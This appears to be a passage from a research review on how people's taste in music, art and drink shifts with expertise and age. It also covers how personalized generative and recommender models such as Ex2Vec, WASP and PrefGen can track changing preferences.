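People don't leave real sites at random either. McAuley and Leskovec found that those who later left started at about the same level as those who stayed, but progressed more slowly even in their first few reviews. Northeastern University describes a later study of about 30,000 wine drinkers and 50,000 beer drinkers, in which people's language became less confident as they gained experience and then recovered, and they were more likely to leave during the dip. This fits loosely with McAuley and Leskovec's finding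 that people at level 4 were the hardest to predict in three of the five datasets. The experts on such a site are the people who stayed through this stage, and they may have differed from those who left from the beginning.

Following each person separately guards against the simple version of this mistake. But when McAuley and Leskovec compare beginners' and experts' favorite beers, they include beginners who soon left and newcomers whom the model put at level 5 from their first review because they already rated like veterans. A better test of learning would compare the early and later ratings of only those people who went through all five levels. The model also can't detect people losing expert tastes. A drinker who went back to lager after ten years of stout would stay at the same level.

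### Do experts feel less?

People can give stronger ratings without having stronger feelings. In *Emotionally Numb*, Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues (2021) studied more than 700,000 consumers of films, photography, wine and beer, and found that people reacted with less intense emotion as they became more expert. Some of this evidence comes from following the same wine and beer reviewers over time. They used less emotional language with each additional drink they reviewed, whether or not they liked it, according to Kellogg Insight's *expertise can be a buzzkill*.

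In experiments by Rocklage and colleagues, getting novices to analyze as experts do dulled their emotions, and getting experts to stop analyzing brought theirs back. This makes it more plausible that expertise changes what people feel and not just how they write, and suggests that the change in feeling is at least partly reversible. A difference in writing alone remains possible, since someone who has learned to describe a wine's tannins and acidity has less need to call it amazing, even if she enjoys it as much as ever.

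Experienced reviewers may not give more extreme ratings in general. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues report in *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* that experienced reviewers on TripAdvisor, Qunar and Yelp avoid extreme scores. They suggest that these reviewers consider more aspects of a hotel or restaurant, and few places are excellent or terrible in every respect. Beer has fewer aspects to weigh against each other, which might explain why McAuley and Leskovec found the opposite among beer reviewers. People may also learn different rating habits on different sites.

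### Liking, noticing and knowing what to say

Experts could rate things differently because they have come to like different things, because they notice more, or because they have learned what they ought to say. Older tests of good taste can't separate these explanations. *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity* (Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which people pick the better design in each of 50 pairs and are scored against the choices that eight artists agreed on. A high score could mean that someone sees what the artists saw, or only knows what artists approve of.

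Corradi and colleagues measured how much a visual feature affects a person's liking, without treating any answer as correct. Students in Majorca rated black-and-white patterns that differed in symmetry, complexity, balance and whether their outlines were curved or angular. Their preferences varied widely. On average, they rated curved patterns about a point higher than angular ones on a seven-point scale, but some strongly preferred the angular ones.

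Knowledge of art and interest in art explained little of this. Across two experiments, with 116 and 91 students, the researchers tested 16 possible links between these and the four features. Three were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance, and none appeared in both experiments. In all three, students with more knowledge or interest were less sensitive to the feature. But most students in the first experiment knew very little about art, so the results don't rule out that years of study change how people respond to balance or symmetry.

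Researchers can test whether people notice a difference without asking for their opinions. Goldstein and colleagues describe experiments in which tasters got three glasses, two with the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. When the wines were a producer's regular and reserve bottlings, 40% succeeded, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Half of those who succeeded preferred the reserve. About three quarters of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and people who can't tell two wines apart will split evenly between them, so this result doesn't show that people can notice quality without liking it.

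The explanations predict different results on three kinds of test:

| Test | They like different things | They notice more | They have learned what to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out | No improvement | Improvement | No improvement |
| Rate unfamiliar works without names or prices | Ratings change | Ratings may change | Ratings change only if they recognize a style that experts admire |
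| Choose one to keep, in private | Choices change | Choices may change | Choices stay the same |

Goldstein's trained tasters took only the middle test. They couldn't base their ratings on the price, but they may have recognized the kind of wine their courses praised.

A convincing study would take people who want to join a year-long course, choose at random who starts now and who waits a year, and give everyone all three tests before and after. Because everyone wants the course, enthusiasm could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers would also have to keep testing people who drop out, since testing only those who stay could again make it look as if the course had changed people's taste.

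## How does taste change over a lifetime?

Someone's taste may change between 20 and 60 even if they never become an expert in anything. Music is the best place to look for such changes because old charts show what was popular each year and streaming services record what people of different ages play. But researchers rarely follow the same people for more than a few years, so most of the evidence comes from comparing people of different ages.

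### The songs of one's youth

Holbrook and Schindler (1989), in *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, asked 108 people to rate 28 popular songs released between 1932 and 1986. They studied how liking depends on song-specific age, the listener's age when a song was popular. For someone born in 1950, a hit from 1970 has a song-specific age of 20, and a hit from 1940 has a song-specific age of −10. Holbrook and Schindler related liking to song-specific age with the same kind of curve that Montoya and colleagues used for repeated exposure, and found that liking peaked at a song-specific age of 23.5 years.

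Holbrook and Schindler suggested that people may have a sensitive period for music, like the periods when young animals learn certain things most easily.

The curve accounted for about 71% of the variation in average ratings across song-specific ages, but only about 21% of the variation in individual ratings. A person's opinion of a particular song therefore depends mostly on things other than song-specific age.

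Later replications used more people or more songs. They include *Listening Niches across a Century of Popular Music* (Krumhansl, 2017) and *Farewell to Holbrook & Schindler's (1989) "Song-Specific Age"?* (Kopiez, Weigang and colleagues in Hannover, 2021). An American replication followed in 2022.

| Study | People | Songs | Age at which liking peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and Schindler | 108 | 28, from 1932–1986 | 23.5 |
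| Krumhansl | 1,899 | 100, from 1910–2009 | About 20 |
| Kopiez and colleagues | 162 | 87, from 1930–2017 | 14.2 |
| American replication | 1,036 | 34, from 1950–2016 | 16.8 |

Sources disagree about the peak in Hemming's 2013 German replication. FORRT's *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, a catalogue entry on replications of the original paper, lists it as 17.4. The American researchers attribute a peak of 8.6 to the same study. They also report that the peak moved to 19.2 in a reanalysis that addressed Holbrook and Schindler's objections to outliers and to the type of curve.

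The estimated peak in the American ratings depends heavily on the type of curve used. With the original formula, the initial rise b was 0.0059 and the downward bend c was 0.00029, which puts the peak, b/(2c), at 10 years. But that curve has to fall as steeply as it rises, and liking fell roughly twice as fast as it had risen. A curve that can rise and fall at different rates put the peak at 17.6 years, and two straight lines, one rising and one falling, put it at 16.8.

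The peak may also differ between generations. Krumhansl found a later and clearer peak among people born from the 1940s to the 1960s than among people born afterwards. Kopiez and colleagues found a peak at 22.6 years for participants aged 50 and over, close to the original figure, although the curve fitted their data poorly.

Individuals differ even more. When the American researchers analyzed each person separately, they found a statistically clear rise and fall in only 13% of people. With only 34 ratings per person, such a test will miss many real peaks. Still, the estimated peaks varied so widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 years, that the average is a poor guide to any one listener.

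### A peak that nobody has

Kopiez and colleagues doubt that song-specific age has much lifelong influence. Each participant rated 18 excerpts chosen at random from the 87 hits, and the curve accounted for only 18% of the variation, even in the aggregated ratings. The researchers also found four basic patterns, in which ratings stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell over time. A mixture of these patterns might explain why different groups had different peaks.

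An invented example shows how combining listeners with different preferences can create a peak. The songs date from 1930 to 2010. One listener, born in 1940, prefers older songs and gives those from 1930 a 9, then one point less for each later decade. Another, born in 1990, prefers newer songs and gives those from 1930 a 1, then one point more for each later decade.

| Song-specific age | Older listener | Younger listener | Average |
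|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | – | 1 | 1 |
| −40 | – | 3 | 3 |
| −20 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 60 | 2 | – | 2 |

When songs are ordered by the listener's age at their release, the older man's ratings only fall and the younger woman's only rise, but their average peaks between birth and age 20. Each end of the average comes from one listener, because only she can rate songs from 60 years before her birth and only he can rate songs that came out when he was 60.

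This probably isn't the whole explanation. In Krumhansl's survey, people born between 1940 and 1969 liked the music of the 1960s and 1970s more than earlier or later music, and two straight-line preferences like these would not produce such a peak within one generation.

But people born later also especially liked music from the 1960s, as well as from the 1940s and 1980s. Song-specific age accounted for 62% of the variation in Krumhansl's average ratings, and adding the decade of the music raised this to 86%. Some of the apparent preference for music from one's youth may therefore be a liking for 1960s music that many people share, including people who weren't alive then.

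### Liking a song and remembering it

People remember unusually many events from between the ages of about 10 and 30, a pattern called the reminiscence bump. It also appears for songs. In *The distribution of memories for popular songs in old age*, 90 people aged 58 to 86 listened to excerpts from 31 German hits and recognized more of the songs that had been popular when they were between 10 and 30. This is a finding about memory and doesn't show that they liked those songs more, since people can recognize songs they dislike.

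According to the University of Jyväskylä's *Global study shows why the songs from our teens leave a lasting mark* (2025), Iballa Burunat and colleagues asked nearly 2,000 people in 84 countries to name a piece of music that meant a great deal to them. People most often chose music from when they were around 17, though the peak came earlier for men (about 16) than for women (after 19). From their mid-forties, women often named recent songs connected with their current lives. This doesn't fit the idea that adolescence settles musical taste for good, although the study compared women of different ages rather than following the same women over time.

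The BBC radio program *Desert Island Discs* asks guests which eight recordings they would take to a desert island. Loveday, Woy and Conway (2020), in *The self-defining period in autobiographical memory*, analyzed the choices of 80 guests. For 309 of the 640 choices, they could estimate the guest's age when the piece mattered most, and half of these ages fell between 10 and 30. If a 60-year-old's choices were spread evenly over their life, about a third would fall in that range.

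Guests most often chose a record because it recalled a person, place or period. They have to talk about their choices on air, so they may favor records they can tell a story about. The researchers could also date a choice most easily when the guest told such a story, so the other 331 choices may include more music that guests simply enjoy.

The best studies ask the same people about both liking and memories. The Artful Parent, a parenting website, describes one in which 470 adults in France saw the titles and performers of 111 hits and rated each song for familiarity, liking and personal memories. In three of the four age groups, people associated the most memories with songs from when they were around 10 to 14. That is earlier than most of the peaks for liking, but the difference could be due to the songs, the countries or the fact that participants did not hear the music.

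Krumhansl also found that groups liked the music they recognized, with a correlation of 0.92. People may like the songs of their youth because of the memories, or because they have heard those songs most often and find them familiar. When she asked whether people would choose to hear similar songs, their answers had a correlation of 0.87 with recognition. This suggests that the liking extends beyond the particular hits, which matters for a music generator, since a new song in a 1980s style comes with no memories of the 1980s. But people were only predicting what they would choose, and "similar songs" may have made them think of other hits they already knew.

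### Age, birth year and calendar year

If a survey finds that 70-year-olds like rap less than 20-year-olds do, the reason may be that people lose interest in rap as they age, or that today's 70-year-olds never liked it because they grew up before it existed. Following the 20-year-olds for 50 years would avoid comparing two generations, but any change in their taste could then come from changes in rap itself or in everyone's opinion of it, rather than from aging.

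| Comparison | What stays the same | What the comparison can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| People of different ages in one year | Calendar year | Age and birth year |
| The same people in different years | Birth year | Age and calendar year |
| People of the same age in different years | Age | Birth year and calendar year |

Combining all three doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person's age is always the calendar year minus the birth year. Suppose each has a steady effect on liking:

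liking = p × age + q × birth year + r × calendar year

A person's age plus their birth year always equals the calendar year. If a model gives each of the three a constant effect per year on taste, adding the same number to the effects of age and birth year and subtracting it from the effect of calendar year leaves every prediction unchanged. No amount of data can show which set of effects is right, so researchers have to assume something, for example that the calendar year has no effect of its own.

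Song-specific age is the song's year minus the listener's birth year, so it has the same problem. The problem affects steady trends but not bends, so a survey can show that liking rises and then falls with song-specific age, but the exact age of the peak is less certain. If everyone likes older songs a bit more, the peak will appear at a younger age than it otherwise would.

There is some evidence that both age and generation matter. *Music through the ages*, which used surveys of more than 250,000 people, reports that young people listen to music more often than middle-aged people and consider it more important. It compared people of different ages, so birth year rather than age could explain some of the difference. CultureCase (2025), a website that summarizes research on the arts, describes a comparison with surveys from 1973 and 2008, which suggests that the genres popular in a generation's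 youth shape its taste.

Attitudes can also change across a whole country. Omar Lizardo and Sara Skiles found that dislike of most kinds of music was less common among Americans surveyed in 2012 than among those surveyed in 1993, with the biggest declines for rap and heavy metal (CultureCase, *Changing patterns of musical tastes*, 2016). A researcher who had followed one group over those years might have concluded that people become more tolerant as they age. But the change reflects both the period and the new generations that had replaced some of the older people by 2012.

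### Do listeners settle down?

Streaming records show what people actually play, and sometimes cover the same person for years. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) used 15 years of records from Last.fm, which logs what its users play on other platforms. The data cover more than 40,000 users, 542 million plays and over a million songs, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*.

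Researchers found that teenagers mostly play current popular music and share many favorites with one another. People listen to a wider range of music as they enter adulthood, then a narrower range as they age. Their listening also becomes more unusual, so older listeners share fewer favorites with others their age. They keep playing new music but often return to the songs of their youth.

Only part of this evidence can come from following individuals. The underlying database, JKU's *LFM-2b Dataset*, gives each user's age and the time of each play, so researchers can see how one person's listening changes. But the data span only 15 years, so a curve from age 15 to 65 has to combine the records of different people. Most individual records are probably much shorter than 15 years, too. The average user has about 13,500 plays, which someone who plays 30 songs a day would reach in 15 months.

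The older users may also be unrepresentative. A 60-year-old who logs every song on Last.fm probably cares more about music than most people that age, and so may have more unusual favorites.

Whether listeners explore less as they age depends on what counts as exploring. In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019. They counted a play as a discovery if it was the subscriber's first play of that track in the data. Discoveries made up about 16% of plays among people aged 18 to 24 and 26% among those aged 55 to 64, so by this measure older listeners seemed to explore more.

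However, a woman who has owned a Beatles album since 1969 would "discover" it when she first played it on Spotify. Older listeners' discoveries may often be old favorites like this. That probably explains much of the difference between the age groups, because they discovered music released since 2014 at about the same rate.

Mok and colleagues also measured diversity, meaning how different a person's tracks are from one another. They placed tracks close together if users often put them in the same playlists, then measured how spread out each person's listening was. On this measure, the youngest group's listening became more diverse over the four years, while that of people over 45 became the least diverse. This roughly matches the broadening and narrowing on Last.fm. Discovery and diversity were only weakly correlated (0.19), so a person can play hundreds of new songs that are all similar.

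*Time after Time*, by Hanson, Anderton and colleagues, reports that Spotify users also play more nostalgic music as they age. About 17,500 listeners labeled songs as nostalgic or not, and the researchers used these labels to train a model. They then applied it to five and a half years of listening by about 400,000 people in Brazil, Spain, Britain and the United States. Listeners agreed with 71% of the model's nostalgic labels, but the model identified only 48% of the songs they considered nostalgic.

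The program's inputs included the listener's birth year and age when the song came out, so its predictions may build in some of the link between age and nostalgia. Older people also have more past to be nostalgic about, so they could do more nostalgic listening without having come to like new music less.

### People who moved to another state

In *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity*, Way, Gil and colleagues (2019) tested whether adolescence fixes musical taste completely or whether adults' taste changes when they move somewhere with different music. They used the records of 16 million American Spotify users and sorted the 10,000 most-played artists into 200 genres according to which artists people played one after another. Each listener's profile was the share of their plays in each genre, and each state's profile combined the plays of everyone living there.

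To look for short-term changes, the researchers formed 592,716 pairs, matching each person who moved to another state in the summer of 2017 with someone of the same gender and age group who stayed in the old state. They compared how each person's profile changed between spring and autumn. In samples from these pairs, movers' taste grew no closer to the new state's, and no further from the old state's, than the taste of people who stayed. Any differences were mostly within normal month-to-month variation.

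To study long-term effects, Way and colleagues had to guess where people used to live. If someone spent at least two of three Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays in another state, the researchers assumed the person used to live there. They paired these people with similar listeners who still lived in that state, making 469,935 pairs.

About 64% of the movers had listening tastes closer to those of their old state than to those of their new one. But 57.5% of movers leaned more towards the new state than people who had stayed did, compared with the 50% expected if the two groups didn't differ. Living somewhere else thus seems to change adult taste a little.

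The long-term comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the short-term one because it lacks data on people's taste before they moved. Someone who already loves country music may be more likely to move to Nashville. Some people may also have spent the holidays somewhere they had never lived.

The study could also have missed a real effect for other reasons. New York State includes both Manhattan and small farming towns, so a state is a crude measure of someone's surroundings. Streaming also lets people keep listening to the same music after they move. Way and colleagues suspect that moving changed taste more when local radio stations and record shops limited what people could hear.

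They also found that people play a relatively large amount of music released when they were between 10 and 20. Han, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that listeners in China responded most strongly to music released when they were about 13 (*Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks*). The study used lists of favorites from users aged 12 to 40, so it can't show whether the preference lasts into old age.

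A 50-year-old plays more 1980s music than a 20-year-old does, but listeners of all ages in the American data mostly played recent music, and songs less than a year old made up 28% of all plays. A model that gave the 50-year-old only 1980s music would fit her taste poorly.

### Pictures, films and books

There is little comparable evidence for pictures and books, partly because there are no weekly charts of paintings that researchers could use to work out how old someone was when a picture was popular. Krumhansl notes that researchers have found reminiscence bumps for films as well as music, but people don't necessarily prefer the things they remember best.

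Pugach and colleagues found that elderly people ranked pictures less consistently than younger adults did. This suggests that a model would need more ratings from a 75-year-old than from a 30-year-old to distinguish a change in taste from noise. The finding does not show which pictures people come to prefer as they get older.

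## How can a personalized creative model keep up with a taste that moves?

A personalized creative model learns from a user's past choices, but the user's taste can change. Old choices help average out the noise in the user's answers, but they may reflect a taste the user no longer has. Recent choices reflect the current taste, but there are fewer of them, so one unusual week can distort the taste profile.

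A common compromise is exponential forgetting, in which the weight of each rating halves every *h* days, where *h* is the half-life. A rating that is *a* days old has a weight of 0.5^(*a*/*h*).

### How fast should a model forget?

In an invented example, a man rates one boldly colored image a day, out of 10. His true liking for such images is 7, but a single rating typically differs from that by 1.5 points. The model estimates his liking with a weighted average of all his ratings, in which a rating's weight halves with each half-life that passes. With a half-life of 7 days, this average is about as reliable as a plain average of 20 ratings and typically misses by 0.33 points. With a half-life of 90 days, it is about as reliable as a plain average of 260 ratings and typically misses by 0.09 points.

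His liking then drops to 4. The table gives the model's estimates, leaving out noise, for a lasting drop and for a mood that ends after a week.

| Days since the drop | Lasting change, 7-day half-life | Lasting change, 90-day half-life | One-week mood, 7-day half-life | One-week mood, 90-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 14 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
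| 90 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

After 7 days the man has given the same ratings in both cases, so any half-life gives the same estimate for a new taste as for a passing mood. The short half-life moves the estimate halfway to 4, which helps if the change lasts and hurts if it doesn't. With the long half-life, the mood hardly changes the estimate, but three months after a lasting change the estimate is still 1.5 points too high.

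A model could keep both averages. When they diverge, the person's taste or mood has probably changed, and another week of ratings will often show which. By day 14, the average with the short half-life is 4.8 after a lasting change and 6.3 after a mood, a gap much larger than its usual noise. The extra week would not rule out satiation, though, since boredom can easily last longer than that.

Taste can also change gradually. If the man's liking falls steadily by one point a year, the 90-day average misses by about 0.37 points, mostly because it lags, and the 7-day average misses by about 0.33, mostly because of noise. A 30-day half-life misses by about 0.20. The best half-life therefore differs between people, depending on how noisy their answers are and how fast their taste changes. If elderly users are less consistent, as Pugach and colleagues found, they may need a longer half-life.

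Suppose the model discounts ratings by their age in days, with a 7-day half-life. If the man stays away for six months and then rates one image, that rating determines almost the whole estimate. Measuring age by the number of later ratings avoids this, but then his absence doesn't reduce the weight of his old ratings, even though his taste may have changed while he was away.

### Do recent choices predict better?

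In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) used real people's writing to test the value of recent data. They gave a language model one batch of a person's earlier texts and measured how well it predicted that person's later ones. The scores below are cross-entropies, which are lower when the model assigns the real text a higher probability.

| Earlier texts given to the model | Amazon reviews | Research abstracts |
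|---|---|---|
| The same person's most recent | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| The same person's, from a random earlier time | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| The same person's oldest | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |
| Somebody else's | 2.539 | 2.058 |

For reviews, the oldest texts helped about a third as much as the most recent ones, but for abstracts, using them was slightly worse than using none. This supports giving older texts somewhat less weight, but much of the effect could come from changes in subject matter. A researcher who moves from proteins to galaxies will write very different abstracts even if her taste in prose stays the same.

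Commercial generators face this problem too. Suppose a Midjourney user's taste changes after 200 ratings. If every rating counts equally, it would take another 200 to move the profile halfway to the new taste. Starting a new profile would take only 40 ratings, but the user would lose the preferences that haven't changed. Suno faces a similar decision with My Taste, because a user's usual genres this month may differ from their usual genres over two years.

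### Getting bored of a song and recovering

People get bored of particular things and often enjoy them again later, which a single half-life can't capture because it discounts all of a person's old choices at the same rate. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) models this pattern for songs. The same Deezer researchers found, in their study of new albums, that listening rose slightly and then fell.

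Ex2Vec gives every user and every song a position in a space with 64 dimensions. The distance between a user and a song represents how unfamiliar or difficult the song is for that user. Each time the user plays the song, the distance shrinks:

distance = starting distance − λ × sum of 1 / √(time since each play + c)

The sum covers all the user's past plays of that song. λ sets how much each play matters to this user, and c stops a very recent play from having an enormous effect. The distance can't go below zero. To model forgetting, the formula shrinks each play's contribution with time, so the song gradually moves back to its starting distance.

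Interest then depends on the distance:

interest = α × distance + β × distance² + a constant for the user and song

When β is negative, interest follows an inverted U that peaks at a middle distance, with songs too far away being strange and songs too close being boring. The last step converts interest into the probability that the user plays the song instead of skipping it. The program learns all the positions and most of the other numbers from records of plays and skips.

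The numbers below are invented. The song starts at a distance of 10, and a listener plays it once a day for five days. Interest peaks at 10 points when the distance is 6.

| Moment | Distance | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first play | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| After the first play | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| After the second | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| After the third | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| After the fifth | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| A week after the last play | 6.8 | 9.7 |
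| A month after the last play | 8.3 | 7.4 |

After five plays of a song, a listener is getting bored. A week's break brings her interest back almost to its peak. After a month's break it is lower again, this time because the song is becoming unfamiliar.

Ex2Vec uses one distance for both habituation and tedium, whereas Berlyne's account separates them. In Ex2Vec, a break therefore can't remove the boredom and leave the familiarity. The model also can't represent drift, such as a song becoming an acquired taste, because every effect of listening eventually wears off.

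Some other models shift a user's whole taste towards whatever they just played. Ex2Vec changes only the user's distance to that song, on the reasonable grounds that someone who discovers the Rolling Stones can still like the Beatles. But hearing one song then doesn't change the user's distance to similar songs, which Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An image generator would have to measure the user's distance to a style instead of to a single work.

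### How well does Ex2Vec predict?

The researchers used Deezer records from August to December 2022 for songs released that August. They counted a song as played if the user heard more than 80% of it. To check for the inverted U, they grouped the records by how many times a song came on for a user. In every group, users played the song about 62% of the time at first. This share rose and later fell for songs that came on 17 to 50 times, but only fell for songs that came on 5 to 16 times.

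Grouping records by their total number of exposures may produce part of the final decline. A record ends when the listener stops hearing the song, and people are more likely to drop a song they have just skipped. Suppose a listener's interest stays constant, so that she always has a 70% chance of playing the song through. If she drops it for good after 20% of her skips but only 5% of her full plays, then about 63% of final exposures are skips, compared with 27% of earlier ones. A group that combines records of 17 to 27 exposures would therefore show a decline from the 17th exposure onwards, even if no listener's interest had changed. A decline that starts well before the 17th exposure would need another explanation.

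Sguerra and colleagues ran the prediction test on about 3,600 users and 878 songs. They removed all of a user's records for some songs, trained the model on the rest, and predicted whether the user played or skipped those songs at each exposure. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on plays and on skips, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ex2Vec | 64.3% |
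| Predict the same as last time | 59.9% |
| A model of how songs come back into use over time | 58.2% |
| The memory formula without the inverted U | 57.8% |

Ex2Vec is clearly the best of these, but the inverted U may not be the reason. Ex2Vec also learns which users skip a lot and which songs get skipped, while the memory formula and the "same as last time" rule do not. Comparing Ex2Vec with a version that uses a straight line instead of the curve would have been fairer.

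### Giving old comparisons less weight

Many generators learn from people's choices between two outputs. A standard method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the generator to make the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. It normally gives a comparison from last year the same weight as one from yesterday.

Xie and colleagues cite *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that gives older feedback less weight. It multiplies each comparison's weight in training by γ^age, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.95 and age is in weeks, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 weeks. This is exponential forgetting again, applied to training the generator. The same weighting could be used to fit a taste profile like the one Bai and colleagues built, which currently counts every choice equally.

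The drawback is that all past choices lose weight at the same rate. If a woman asks for snow scenes only in December, her choices about snow will have about 8% of their original weight when she asks again the next year, even if her taste hasn't changed. Later methods are more selective, according to Xie and colleagues. One edits only a limited part of the personal weights, another retrains on selected new data while looking up stored old examples, and a third learns from the messages a user sends after seeing an answer.

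WASP, a system for text, needs no retraining for each user. The main language model stays the same, and a second network generates a small set of extra weights for each person. This network keeps a fixed-size summary of the user's history. When new texts arrive, it combines them with the old summary and generates new weights. It learns during training how much of the old summary to keep, so how much it forgets does not depend only on the date.

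The test on real writers used 200 Amazon reviewers and 200 writers of research abstracts. The program had to write each person's next texts and was scored on how many words its versions shared with the real ones.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.279 | 0.399 |
| WASP without a summary carried forward | 0.329 | 0.401 |
| WASP with a summary carried forward | 0.336 | 0.405 |

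For reviews, personalizing at all produced nearly all the improvement. Carrying the summary forward added a little more in both tasks. The texts are by real people and in the order they were written, but it is unknown whether any of the writers' tastes changed.

Updating less often barely lowered the score. One variant of WASP updated only when new texts had become surprising enough, which happened after 36% of the review batches and 26% of the abstract batches. The average score over both tasks fell from 0.3705 to 0.3687. A model can apparently wait for more evidence before changing a profile, at least with this kind of writing.

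Xie and colleagues also tested clear reversals in preference, which they had to simulate. The users in the simulation liked or disliked four film genres. A second batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and left the rest out.

| Method | Correct on reversed preferences | Correct on preferences left out of the update |
|---|---|---|
| WASP with a summary carried forward | 100% | 99.7% |
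| A rival that reads each batch separately and then merges | 33% | 90% |
| WASP without a summary carried forward | 1% | 99% |

So a network can learn to replace one preference and keep the others, which a single discount rate can't do. But the ratings of the four genres contained no mistakes and didn't vary with mood, and the network had trained on 96,000 similar cases. Real users' tastes also seldom change as clearly as a sudden dislike of every horror film.

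### Following a taste in pictures

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an image generator that infers a person's taste from a short list of liked and disliked images, usually 6 to 14. Because the list is short, the system can follow a change in taste if recent images replace old ones. The paper shows an example with one user whose favorite colors change over time. The prompt is always "a beautiful landscape", and the colors of the generated landscapes depend on when the user liked the images in the list. The paper gives no score for this example, so it only illustrates what the system can do.

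A model that uses a time window gives full weight to every choice inside the window and ignores older ones. If the window holds 10 images, two or three careless choices could noticeably change the result.

PrefGen also shows how misleading simulated users can be. Its preference predictor identified the image a user preferred 98.7% of the time for simulated users, but only 53.1% of the time for real people, where guessing would get 50%. Human experts who saw the same examples of real people's choices were right 57.6% of the time. Each simulated user followed a fixed list of about 50 liked and disliked attributes. A real person choosing between two pictures may care more about a badly drawn hand than about the palette. If a predictor does only slightly better than chance at predicting a real person's choices from these examples, it is unlikely to detect when that person's taste changes.

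In the subtitle of *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), "taste evolution" refers to repeated rounds of training for a model that many users share, not to a person changing over time. PALATE chooses among retouched versions of a portrait. It scores each version by adding a part common to everyone, a part for people with similar taste, and a small part for the individual.

The researchers had 25 volunteers rank three professional retouches of each of 1,000 portraits. PALATE correctly predicted 72.8% of preferences between two versions when tested on new portraits and six people left out of the training. The part of the model common to everyone reached 71.8% on its own. Fifty rankings from each new person added only 0.11 percentage points.

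More personal data made one version of the program worse. When it fitted the individual part without restrictions, its score fell from 72.8% to 71.9% after 50 rankings, presumably because it was fitting noise. PALATE avoids this by making smaller corrections when it has fewer rankings. Smaller corrections also make sense after a suspected change in taste, because there are always few new choices to learn from.

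### When the change shows up in conversation

A user who talks to a system may reveal a change in preference without making any new choices. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use such hints. A program generated 360 fictional users and about six months of conversations for each. In one example, a user who enjoys philosophical questions becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't explain how her preference has changed.

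The models then had to choose which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. If a preference had changed, one reply usually matched the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right overall. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, got 63.5% right on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences.

When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated option more often than the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly, with an average of 29%. Still, they were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty must come from something other than the changes. The questions were hard partly because the researchers kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations.

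Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42% when a search gave it only the ten passages that best matched the words of the question. A conversation about a promotion has few words in common with a question about how to phrase advice, so the search tends to miss it. Adding one sentence in which the user states the new preference raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 22 points for GPT-6 Astra.

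Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 real people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described a new experience they were planning and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

The researchers treat this as the share of events that change preferences, and use it to set how often their simulated users change. But it includes retest noise. If 13% of single ratings moved that far by chance, independently of one another, about the same share of events would appear to change someone's preferences. The calculation left out experiences that people had delayed or cancelled, which could show how much ratings move when the experience doesn't happen. Most of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training,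 and many of the preferences concerned things like planning and risk, not art.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million real likes, skips and other actions on social media. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests at a time and draws simulated users from each pool. An apparent change in a simulated user's taste could therefore be a switch from one real person's records to another's. The records also cover only 30 days, which is long enough to show a passing interest in a holiday destination but very short for showing drift in taste.

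Their way of sorting preferences is still useful. An explicit action such as a like counts as 1 point of evidence, and an implicit one such as watching to the end counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term interest needs only 3. Some of the tests check whether a system stops recommending things for a short-term interest after that interest has expired. A generator could similarly use a few recent choices for this week's pictures without changing the user's long-term profile.

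### Bored, changed, or never keen

About 64% of the actions in those social media records were skips. Jiang and colleagues draw no conclusion from a single skip, because the person may just have been busy or scrolling quickly. They infer dislike only from many similar skips in a short time.

Play counts are ambiguous as well. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* that a low count can mean that a listener isn't interested, or that they haven't heard the song often enough to like it yet. A high count may come from plays months ago and no longer reflect the listener's taste. Recommenders still often treat more plays as stronger evidence of liking.

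The researchers instead used 11 million plays and skips on Deezer to estimate how predictable listeners are after different numbers of plays. If about half of the listeners who have played a song a given number of times play it the next time it comes on and half skip it, one more play or skip is weak evidence. Accounting for this uncertainty made recommendations more accurate. The estimates help determine how much weight to give a skip, but not why the person skipped.

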